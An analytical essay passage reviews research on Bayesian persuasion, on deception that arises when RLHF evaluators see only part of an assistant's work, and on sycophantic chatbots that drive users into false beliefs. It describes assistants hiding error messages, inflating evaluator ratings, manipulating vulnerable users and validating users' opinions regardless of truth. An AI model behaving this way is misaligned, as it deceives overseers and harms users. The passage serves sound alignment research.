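2. If the policy changes, she knows the rule by which it does so.
3. She knows the game, including the starting probabilities and what each action does to the world and to her observations.
4. She remembers everything she has observed and done.
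5. She can carry out the calculation, however long it is.

The court example shows what happens when one of the first three fails. The judge applies Bayes' rule correctly in every row below, but her model of the situation is right only in the first row.

| What the judge assumes | What is true | Her belief after a report of guilt | Share of these defendants who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test flags 3/7 of the innocent | The same | 0.5 | 0.5 |
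| The test never flags the innocent | It flags 3/7 of them | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half of prosecutors use a test that never flags the innocent | All of them use the 3/7 test | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| The test flags 3/7 of the innocent | The prosecutor has switched to flagging everyone | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% of defendants are guilty | 30% are | 0.37 | 0.5 |

#### Knowing the policy

A learned assistant's policy is a neural network. Someone who has the network's weights knows the policy in principle, because she can run the network on any history and read off the probability of each action. To use this knowledge, she would have to run the network on every private history the assistant might have had. Someone who only talks to the assistant has to judge its behaviour without the weights. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) allows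 for this by giving the user a model of the chatbot that may differ from its actual behaviour.

She could also learn from experience. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, study a decision-maker who doesn't know the sender's policy and estimates what his messages mean from a record of past cases. In the court example, she would look up how many of the defendants previously reported as guilty really were. As the record grows, the outcome approaches that of Kamenica and Gentzkow. With a short record, her beliefs can be far off. Suppose she has seen three earlier reports of guilt from the 3/7 test, where the correct belief in guilt after such a report is 0.5. There is a one-in-eight chance that all three defendants were guilty, in which case the next report of guilt would make her certain of guilt. There is the same chance that none were, in which case it would make her certain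 of innocence.

This uncertainty also changes what the sender does. With the 3/7 test, the judge's estimate falls below 0.5 about half the time, even when the record is long, and she then acquits. The prosecutor does better by flagging fewer innocent defendants, so the judge can gain from having a limited record. Sood and Best find the opposite effect when the two players want the same thing. If a state is rare, the decision-maker may have seen too few cases to learn what a separate message for it means. The sender may then use the same message for that state and a more common one, if the best action for the common state also works fairly well in the rare one. An assistant that shares the human's goals could therefore tell her less because she has had little practice reading its reports.

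To learn from a record, the human must also eventually find out what was true. Sood and Best show that noisy feedback is enough if it lets her tell the states apart statistically. If she never finds out whether the installations behind her blank logs failed, she has no such feedback, and more blank logs won't help her.

#### A prior over policies

Remark 2.5 requires less than full knowledge of the policy, but its conclusion depends on what the prior is calibrated against. Suppose half of all prosecutors use the 3/7 test and half use one that never flags the innocent, and the judge knows this but can't tell which kind she is facing. After a report of guilt, she believes in guilt with probability 0.3 / 0.45 = 2/3. This is right on average over all prosecutors, but it is too high for those who use the 3/7 test, since only half of the people they report are guilty, and too low for the others.

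This matters for AI systems because one model may serve many people. A user can have a prior that is right for assistants in general and still be wrong in the same direction every time she uses a particular one. Other users of that assistant who share her prior make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out. She can correct her error only if the policies she considers possible would lead her to observe different things.

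Her prior also has to include the true policy, or she can never learn it. Game theorists call this having a grain of truth. It is hard to ensure when the other player is reasoning about her too, because the policies she considers must then include those of agents as sophisticated as herself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs such a set of policies using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. A grain of truth is a weaker condition than calibration, since it requires only that her prior give the true policy a positive probability.

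#### Knowing how the policy changes

The proof of Proposition 2.3 assumes that the human can calculate the new policy from the old one. She can do this only if she knows everything that goes into the update. A developer who retrains an assistant may use other people's conversations and ratings, which the human doesn't see. Even if she knew the training algorithm exactly, she could at best work out a probability distribution over the new policies, which is the case in Remark 2.5. If the update depends on what the assistant privately saw in the last round, she also has to carry her beliefs about those observations into the next round.

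#### Knowing the game

Knowing the policy doesn't help the judge if her prior is wrong, as the last row of the table shows. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between players with different priors, at least one of which must be wrong.

The human also needs a full list of what the assistant can do. If she believes that nobody can edit a log, she gives zero probability to an edited log, and Bayes' rule will never raise that probability above zero. The list is easy to write in the CUDA case, where the assistant has two actions, but an assistant that can run any command on a computer has too many actions to list in advance.

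#### Remembering everything

A human who forgets some of her observations can't compute the belief in Proposition 2.2, which depends on her whole history. She can still be calibrated if she knows how she forgets. Forgetting then works like a garbling of her history, so she is less well informed but makes no systematic error. Selective memory is a more serious problem, because someone who remembers the assistant's correct reports better than its mistakes, and doesn't allow for this, will trust it too much.

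#### Carrying out the calculation

The expanded state grows with every step. With only two states of the world, two possible observations for the assistant and two actions, there are 2⁴² expanded states after 20 steps, or about 4.4 trillion. The human can ignore past states of the world, because only the current one affects what happens next. If the assistant's policy also depends only on its observations, the human has about 2 million combinations to track, but that number still doubles with each step.

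Emmons and colleagues cite results showing that POAGs are NEXP-hard and that the version with shared information is PSPACE-complete. Both results concern the search for the best policies. A human can update her beliefs about an assistant without finding the best policy for either of them, so these results don't measure how hard that update is.

Research on groups shows that Bayesian beliefs can be hard to compute. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, consider people in a network who each receive private evidence and then repeatedly tell their neighbours which state they think most likely. In the worst case, it is PSPACE-hard to compute even whether a member should be almost certain of one state or almost certain of the other. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017) obtains a similar NP-hardness result by turning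 known hard problems into questions about what indirectly observed group members have seen.

These proofs rely on networks of many people, so they don't apply directly to one human with one assistant. But interpreting a single assistant can also be hard, even for a human who knows its policy completely. Suppose the assistant sees 100 yes/no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and writes "ok" in the log exactly when they satisfy a certain logical formula. To work out what "ok" implies about the first fact, the human has to compare the number of combinations that satisfy the formula when that fact is true with the number when it is false. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for every formula.

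Simple policies are much easier to interpret. If the assistant's action depends only on its latest observation, the human needs to track only that observation and the current state of the world, and the calculation at each step does not take longer as the interaction goes on.

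## Deception when feedback rests on partial observations

Someone who rates an AI assistant during training can't know its policy in the way Emmons and colleagues require, because her ratings keep changing that policy. She judges the assistant's work by the part she can see and by what she believes about the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that training on such judgements can reward an assistant for looking better than it is. In their model, the human may hold any belief about what she didn't see, even a miscalibrated one.

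### How a partial view enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for training language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its simplest form, a human sees two records of the assistant's behaviour and picks the one she prefers. An algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how good she would find any record. A second algorithm then trains the assistant to score as highly as possible on the reward model. If the human misjudges what happened in a record, her mistake affects the reward model and therefore the assistant's training.

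Lang and colleagues treat each record as a sequence of states s with a return G(s), the total reward along the way. They assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational, so she usually but not always picks the better option. If she sees every state, she prefers s to s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The number β measures how consistently she picks the better record. With β = 1, she picks a record whose return is higher by 1 about 73% of the time. A learner can infer the difference in return between any two records from these frequencies. With enough comparisons, it recovers G up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

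Now suppose that she sees only a sequence of observations, O(s). Her beliefs form a matrix B with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each sequence of states. The entry B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o, so every row sums to 1. She now chooses between records by her estimate of their return. A learner that assumes she saw everything mistakes this estimate for the true return and infers

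G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over all state sequences s′. G_obs is the return as it looks to the human. For a policy π, J(π) is the average of the true return G, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF selects a policy that maximises J_obs instead of J.

This derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to her. If its appearance varied, her choice frequencies would mix several pairs of estimates, and working backwards from them would no longer give her average estimate. The same problem arises without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the assistant on the choices themselves.

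### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The human's overestimation error for a sequence s is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and her underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under a policy π.

Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy (Definition 4.3). It looks better to the human, and she overestimates its results more.
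- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J than the reference policy (Definition 4.4). She underestimates its results less, but the results are worse.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on the past week would leave the advisor better informed but waste most of the meeting.

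When observations are deterministic, a partial view can make standard RLHF fail only through deceptive inflation, overjustification or both (Theorem 4.5). A policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show at least one of these relative to any policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

The proof rests on one identity. For every sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so for every policy

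Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. If Ē⁺ is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because J is also lower.

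### Hidden error messages

In the first example, an assistant installs Nvidia drivers and may then try to install CUDA. The human's reward is 1 for the drivers, 10 for a successful CUDA installation and -5 for a failed one. The assistant can add code to the command to suppress error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the reward falls by a further r because the human dislikes hidden errors.

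A log that mentions only the drivers has two explanations. Either the assistant stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The human gives the second explanation a probability of p_hide. With r = 1, an installation that works half the time and p_hide = 0.5, the policies compare as follows:

| After the drivers, the assistant | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
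|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Normal logging is best for the human, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and she rates it −4. A hidden failure has a return of −5, but she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped with a return of 1, so she rates the log at the average, −2. Hiding the error therefore lowers the return by 1 but raises her rating by 2, which is deceptive inflation.

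A more suspicious human would prevent it. Hiding errors pays only if p_hide is below 5 / (5 + r), which is 5/6 when r = 1. But suspicion can backfire when the installation is unlikely to work. Suppose it works one time in ten and p_hide = 0.9:

| After the drivers, the assistant | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
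| Installs CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

The assistant should now stop after installing the drivers. But if it stops, the human reads the log as a probable cover-up, so RLHF selects the policy that attempts the next installation where the human can see it. This is overjustification, because the attempt serves only to show the human that nothing is being hidden.

In this example, standard RLHF can never train an agent to stop when it should, whatever the human believes. An attempt with hidden errors either succeeds visibly, which earns the highest rating, or leaves the same log as stopping. As long as CUDA has any chance of installing, the attempt therefore earns a higher rating on average than stopping.

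### Overly verbose logs

In the second example, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a successful install adds nothing to the log. A verbose setting logs successes too, but the human doesn't want to read the output. The paper's formulas imply that, in addition to the reward for installing Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose one 5 − r and a failure −1.

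Here a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the assistant never tried to install it. The human assigns probability p_default to the first explanation. The table omits the reward for Python, which every policy earns, and again uses r = 1 and an installation that succeeds half the time.

| After Python, the assistant | True return J | J_obs if p_default = 0.9 | J_obs if p_default = 0.1 |
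|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Default logging would serve the human best, but RLHF selects one of two other policies, depending on how trusting she is. If she is trusting, the assistant stops and lets her assume that NumPy is there. If she is sceptical, it prints a long log that proves the installation worked. The policy switches at p_default = 0.3. RLHF never selects default logging, because the human can't distinguish its successes from stopping but can see its failures.

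The trusting case also shows that the labels can fit oddly. Stopping is deceptive inflation because it raises the human's overestimation error from 0 to 4.5. It also counts as overjustification because it lowers her underestimation error from 0.25 to 0 and has a lower true return, even though an assistant that stops has told her nothing. Her underestimation error falls only because there are no quiet successes left for her to doubt.

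Lang and colleagues checked both examples by training on the choices of a simulated human. They fitted a reward for each state to her choice probabilities over 28 pairs of records, then computed the optimal policy for those rewards. In each of the four settings above, all ten training runs gave the policy that the theory predicts. They also varied r and the human's beliefs. In the CUDA example, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four of the new settings, where the assistant learned verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would stop. The simulated human follows the model's assumptions exactly, so these experiments test the mathematics but do not show how real evaluators behave.

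### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 4.5 compares policies that are each optimal under only one of the two measures. The version in the paper's appendix omits this condition and fails when two policies tie. In the CUDA example with even odds, r = 1 and p_hide exactly 5/6, hiding errors and normal logging both have an apparent return of 3.5, so RLHF might settle on either. Hiding errors has a lower true return and an overestimation error of 0.5, but it isn't deceptive inflation because it doesn't look better than normal logging. It isn't overjustification either, because the underestimation error is 0 for both policies.

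An error in the human's estimate can also be harmless. In another example from the appendix, RLHF selects the optimal action even though the human overestimates it. The human overestimates it because its result looks the same as a better one, but the action that aims for that better result usually ends badly. The definitions don't label this case as a failure, since the optimal policy has the same error.

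An assistant may even hide things that it didn't cause. Suppose an episode sometimes starts in a bad state worth −10. The assistant could then pass through a useful state worth 1, but this would reveal to the human how the episode began. If it skips the useful state, she can't tell the episode from one that started in the useful state, and she considers the two equally likely. With later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the honest route has a return of −9.1, and she rates it correctly. The shortcut has a return of −10, but she rates it at (−10 + 1) / 2 = −4.5, so RLHF selects the shortcut.

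In some cases, no way of choosing between observations would let the human train the assistant to act well. Say the assistant can press button a, b or c. Button c usually gives the best result, which the human can't tell apart from the result of b, but it occasionally gives the result of a. If she prefers how the result of b looks, training selects b, because b gives that look every time. If she prefers how the result of a looks, training selects a. The assistant has no reason to press c under either preference, even though c has the best result.

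In this model, the human's observations depend only on the state and not directly on the assistant's actions. Lang and colleagues fit hidden errors into the model by treating a failure with a suppressed message and a failure with a visible message as two different states. They leave out assistants that tell the human what happened, such as one that manages her savings and falsely assures her that they are growing. A modeller could include such reports by making the assistant's latest message part of the state. The human's belief matrix would then have to account for how much she trusts those reports.

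### When the human knows the policy

In Appendix D.2, Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs(π) = J(π) if the human knows π and the environment and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The proof does not assume that observations are deterministic. Her estimate after each observation equals the expected return given that observation, so averaging her estimates over all observations gives the policy's expected return. For ratings, this result is the counterpart of Emmons and colleagues' calibration propositions.

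In the first CUDA case, a human who knows that the assistant hides errors reads a log without CUDA as a certain failure and rates it at −5 instead of −2. The policy's apparent return is then 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 5 = 3, which equals its true return. If she knows instead that the assistant always stops after the drivers, she rates the same log at 1. Normal logging correctly ranks highest, with a return of 3.5.

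Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. During RLHF, the human would have to revise her beliefs every time training changed the assistant.

The result also concerns only averages. A human who knows the error-hiding policy but sees no log could rate every episode at 3. She would underestimate each success by 8 and overestimate each failure by 8, but these errors would cancel out, so her average rating of the policy would be correct.

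### Correcting for the human's beliefs

A more practical repair leaves the human as she is and changes the learner. If the learner knows her belief matrix B, it can look for a return function that explains her choices given what she believed. Theorem 5.2 describes how much it can find out. Two return functions produce the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus some function G′ that meets two conditions:

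- Her estimate of G′ is 0 for every sequence of observations, so adding it changes none of her ratings.
- G′ is itself a sum of rewards for individual states.

Lang and colleagues call the set of these functions the ambiguity. If it contains only the zero function, her choices determine the return up to a constant, and the learner can find the best policy.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The learner can compute the value of stopping after Python from other records, because the return is a sum of rewards for states that also appear in those records. This value is 0 if we leave out the reward for Python. If the human rates the uncertain log at 0.5 and the learner has the probability she gave a quiet success, 0.1, then a quiet success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A trusting human, who gives a quiet success a probability of 0.9, rates the same log at 4.5, which again gives 5.

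The CUDA example remains ambiguous. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so a learner can infer only an average of the two values from the human's rating. If she considers both cases equally likely, the learner could assign 110 to successes with suppressed error messages and −90 to ordinary successes, instead of 10 to each, and still predict all her choices. An assistant trained on these values would suppress error messages every time.

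Lang and colleagues repeated their four experiments with a learner that was given B. It found the optimal policy in three of them, whereas standard RLHF found it in none. In the other, the first CUDA case, it still learned to hide errors. The second CUDA case has the same kind of ambiguity, and they attribute the learner's success there to luck. In a further example, some return functions that fit the human's choices lead to policies even worse than the one standard RLHF selects.

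Nobody knows a real person's belief matrix B exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that, when there is no ambiguity and the learner's version of B is off by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most ρ times the size of the true return times a factor that depends on B. That factor can be large when the human's ratings barely depend on the quantity of interest. In the NumPy example with a sceptical human, a learner that assumes p_default = 0.11 when it is really 0.1 values a quiet success at 0.5 / 0.11 ≈ 4.5 instead of 5. With a trusting human, a learner that assumes 0.91 when the true value is 0.9 gets 4.5 / 0.91 ≈ 4.9. The same error in the assumed belief makes the inferred value about eight times as inaccurate when the human is sceptical.

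### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model the human's beliefs about features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw, instead of probabilities over whole histories of a computer's states, which people don't form. The true return of a record is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the human likes it. The human's rating applies the same weights to the features she believes are present. The model also covers a human who sees everything but fails to understand it.

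In one of their examples, an evaluator rates code for four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She sees four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since she believes that none of them has a vulnerability, her ratings carry no information about how much she dislikes vulnerabilities. A learner could conclude that she likes them without contradicting her feedback.

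Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that she notices solves the problem. Suppose this piece otherwise matches the one whose flaw she missed, and that she gives a valid program 2 points and subtracts 4 for a vulnerability. She rates the fifth piece −2 and the piece with the missed flaw 2. A learner that knows what she believed about each piece can infer from the difference that a vulnerability is worth −4, and correct the mistaken rating from 2 to −2.

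More generally, the ambiguity vanishes if the features of every possible record are a linear combination of the features that the human believes she has seen (Theorem 2.11). Her beliefs can be false, but the learner has to know them. The learner also needs its own way of detecting features, including vulnerabilities the human can't find, or it couldn't apply the corrected values to new code.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the learner know the human's beliefs exactly. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the other allows. If the learner's model covers the human's true model and has no ambiguity, the learner infers the correct return (Theorem 3.2). Adding features to the learner's model makes it more likely to cover the human's, but cannot reduce its ambiguity and may increase it.

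Assumptions about the human's values can reduce the ambiguity. In an example with a robot hand and a button on a small grid, the human sees the grid from below and can't distinguish some mirrored positions. If the learner allows that she may value mirrored positions differently, it can add 1 to the reward for pressing the button in one position and subtract 1 in its mirror image without changing any rating. If it assumes that she doesn't care about orientation, it can't make this change, and her feedback determines the return.

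For practical use, Lang and Forré propose taking both the features and the human's beliefs about them from large pretrained models. They point to research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Their theory doesn't establish whether a model built this way would cover a real evaluator's beliefs, which is an empirical question.

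### Trained systems that mislead evaluators

Evaluators' false beliefs affected training before anyone formalised the problem. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model edited a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist.

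In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had human evaluators with limited time or expertise judge answers to questions and solutions to programming problems. Models trained with RLHF led the evaluators to think the work was better than it was.

To find out whether the learned reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, rewarding answers only if they were right and programs only if they passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, training did not reward better explanations, and the models' explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark the answers as "unsure".

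In Lang and colleagues' terms, this training raised J and left J_obs roughly unchanged. The evaluators failed to credit correct work, much as the sceptical human fails to credit quiet NumPy installations. An assistant trained on their approval would have earned more reward for a persuasive explanation than for a correct answer. The comparison supports Wen and colleagues' view that the learned reward taught models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the evaluators' lack of information and how much from their lack of skill.

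Feedback can also come from a system's users, for example when they press a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in realistic settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

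The model of Lang and colleagues has a single human with a fixed set of beliefs, so it doesn't cover differences between users. With many users, a policy can lead a few of them to overestimate its results while the average overestimate stays small. If the vulnerable 2% overestimate their results by 5 and everyone else judges correctly, Ē⁺ over all users is only 0.1. Spot checks can also miss this behaviour, since a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of containing no vulnerable user.

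## Rational users who misjudge a sycophantic chatbot

A sycophantic chatbot chooses replies that validate the user's stated opinion. Training on human approval can produce this behaviour. Two papers model a user who talks to such a chatbot and applies Bayes' rule without mistakes. Chandra and colleagues simulate her conversations, while Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derive how her beliefs change and test the prediction on people. In both models, she goes wrong because she misjudges how the chatbot chooses its replies.

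Chandra and colleagues want to explain "delusional spiraling", in which people hold outlandish beliefs with confidence after long chatbot conversations. They describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

### One round of conversation

In the model, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which is true, or dangerous, which is false. She starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

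1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, such as the result of a new study and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact independently supports the true hypothesis with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed.
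3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever report would most raise her belief in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the report is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own model of how the chatbot chooses.

The chatbot validates the user's latest opinion, whichever hypothesis that opinion favours, and its reply changes what she is likely to say in the next round.

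A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. Each report suggesting that vaccines are dangerous, even an accurate one, therefore multiplies her odds for that false view by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and each report suggesting that they are safe divides those odds by 1.5. She reaches 99% confidence in the false view, or odds of 99 to 1, once the reports favouring it outnumber the others by 12, since 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is only 86.

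Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false view within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also varied whether the chatbot could invent facts and whether the user knew that it might be sycophantic:

| | Chatbot that can invent facts | Chatbot that only selects true facts |
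|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise from almost none to 50% of conversations at full sycophancy | Fewer spirals, but significantly more than with an impartial chatbot from a rate of 0.1 |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; significantly more than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 | Fewer spirals than for the naive user, but more than with the inventing chatbot; significantly above the impartial level from a rate of 0.2 |

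The next table gives the naive user's chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false view if the conversation has no time limit (own calculation, directly from the settings). Stopping after 100 rounds lowers these figures somewhat.

| Sycophancy rate | Chatbot that can invent facts | Chatbot that only selects true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

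Even an impartial chatbot misleads a few users, because a run of unrepresentative facts can occur by chance. At full sycophancy, the chatbot that invents facts provides no information about vaccines. It repeats the user's opinion to her as evidence, so she becomes certain of one view or the other with equal probability.

To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of invention, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals among naive users than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above 0. At a rate of 0.5, random invention would eventually bring 9% of them to 99% confidence in the false view, compared with 31% for sycophantic invention. The difference comes from the feedback between the user's opinions and the chatbot's replies.

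The rate of sycophancy in real chatbots is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and colleagues (2025) for a rate of 50% to 70% in leading models. Batista and Griffiths report from the same study that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. The share of replies that ignore the truth may therefore be well below half.

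### Misleading with true facts

A chatbot that never invents anything can still choose which of its two facts to report. Suppose the chatbot is fully sycophantic, and each fact points to safety with probability 0.6 and to danger with probability 0.4. If the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot reports danger unless both facts point to safety, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she has said that vaccines are safe, it reports danger only when both facts point to danger, which gives a probability of 0.4² = 0.16.

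When she considers the two views equally likely, she voices each half the time and hears reports of danger 40% of the time, as often as she would from an impartial chatbot. If she is 90% confident that vaccines are dangerous, the share of reports of danger rises to 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.16 ≈ 59%. Above about 71% confidence, most of the reports she hears are of danger, and she tends to drift further towards that false view.

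The naive user wrongly gives every report the same weight. Someone who knew how the chatbot selects facts would give more weight to disagreement than to agreement. After she says that vaccines are dangerous, a supporting report should raise her odds only by a factor of 0.84 / 0.64 ≈ 1.3, because the chatbot could usually have found one even if vaccines were safe. A contradicting report should divide her odds by 0.36 / 0.16 = 2.25, because the chatbot gives one only when both facts contradict her.

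With these weights, the selected fact is on average better evidence than one picked at random. An impartial report provides an average of 0.12 bits of evidence for the truth, measured by the base-2 logarithm of the change in the user's odds. A selected report provides 0.14 or 0.17 bits, depending on which opinion she voiced (own calculation). Neither kind of report is a garbling of the other, so which one is more useful depends on the decision she faces. In this model, selecting true facts to please the user misleads her when she doesn't know how the chatbot selects them, but it doesn't have to leave her less informed.

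### The informed user

The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. She first considers every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then updates her beliefs about the vaccines and the rate together after each reply. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with whatever she just said, she concludes that the rate is high and gives its replies less weight.

She assumes that the chatbot chooses its sycophantic replies to please a naive user who believes it is impartial. The simulated chatbot does choose them this way, so her model of it is correct, except that she doesn't know how often it is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues describe her as fully aware of the chatbot's strategy, which implies that she also knows whether it can invent facts.

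On average, the user learns roughly how sycophantic the chatbot is. If it is highly sycophantic and can invent facts, her belief about vaccines stays near 50% because she has no reliable source. If it is less sycophantic, she usually learns the truth. Some informed users still spiral, which Chandra and colleagues compare to the prosecutor's success in Bayesian persuasion.

### How far "ideal Bayesians" can spiral

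The paper's title claims that delusional spiralling occurs "even in ideal Bayesians". United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* stresses the word "ideal" and describes the simulated user as the most epistemically rigorous kind. This is misleading for the 50% result, because the naive user calculates perfectly but starts out certain that the chatbot is impartial. That belief is false, and no amount of agreement from the chatbot can change it.

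A user whose model is right can't spiral nearly as often. Chandra and colleagues do not state a limit, but one follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result about sequences of bets (own calculation):

1. Imagine many conversations. Vaccines are dangerous in half of them and safe in the other half, and the sycophancy rates follow the user's prior.
2. Because the user is calibrated, she is wrong at most 1% of the time when she first reaches 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. There must be at least 99 correct cases for every wrong one.
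3. The correct cases can't outnumber the conversations in which vaccines really are dangerous.
4. Conversations in which vaccines are safe are equally common, so she wrongly reaches 99% confidence in at most 1/99 of them, or about 1%.

The argument can also be written using a ratio, M, which is the probability of everything the user has seen if vaccines are dangerous divided by its probability if they are safe, with both averaged over her prior on the sycophancy rate. M starts at 1, and if vaccines are safe, its expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 99 is then at most 1/99, however long the conversation lasts. If the user started with an even prior, M = 99 means she is 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous.

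This limit applies to the average over sycophancy rates, but each simulation fixes the rate. An informed user could therefore spiral more than 1% of the time at some sycophancy rates if she spirals less often at others. She could spiral more than 5% of the time over at most about a fifth of the range of sycophancy rates. If she knew the chatbot's exact rate, the limit would apply at each rate separately.

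The results for informed users are consistent with this. When the chatbot can invent facts, spirals become more common at low and moderate rates of sycophancy, then decline at higher rates as users find it easier to detect. Konigsberg (2026) simulated the model again in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found that, at a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of naive users became deluded but effectively no informed users did.

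The comparison with the prosecutor also depends on the threshold. If the judge required 99% confidence to convict instead of 50%, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3 / 0.99 ≈ 30.3% of defendants convicted, and almost all of them would be guilty.

The number of spirals is also an imperfect measure of harm to an informed user. A chatbot that told her nothing would never cause one, because her belief would stay at 50%. A more informative chatbot moves her belief further, so it can bring her to 99% confidence in the wrong view more often while also teaching her more. This may help explain why the chatbot that only selects true facts caused more spirals among informed users than the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect among true facts, but informed users may also disregard a chatbot that invents them.

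Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase in spirals matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. The increase should be measured against the rate with an impartial chatbot. On their settings, about 0.7% of users would still reach 99% confidence in the false view after 100 rounds with one. Chandra and colleagues recommend reducing sycophancy, because neither stopping the chatbot from making things up nor warning users removes the whole increase.

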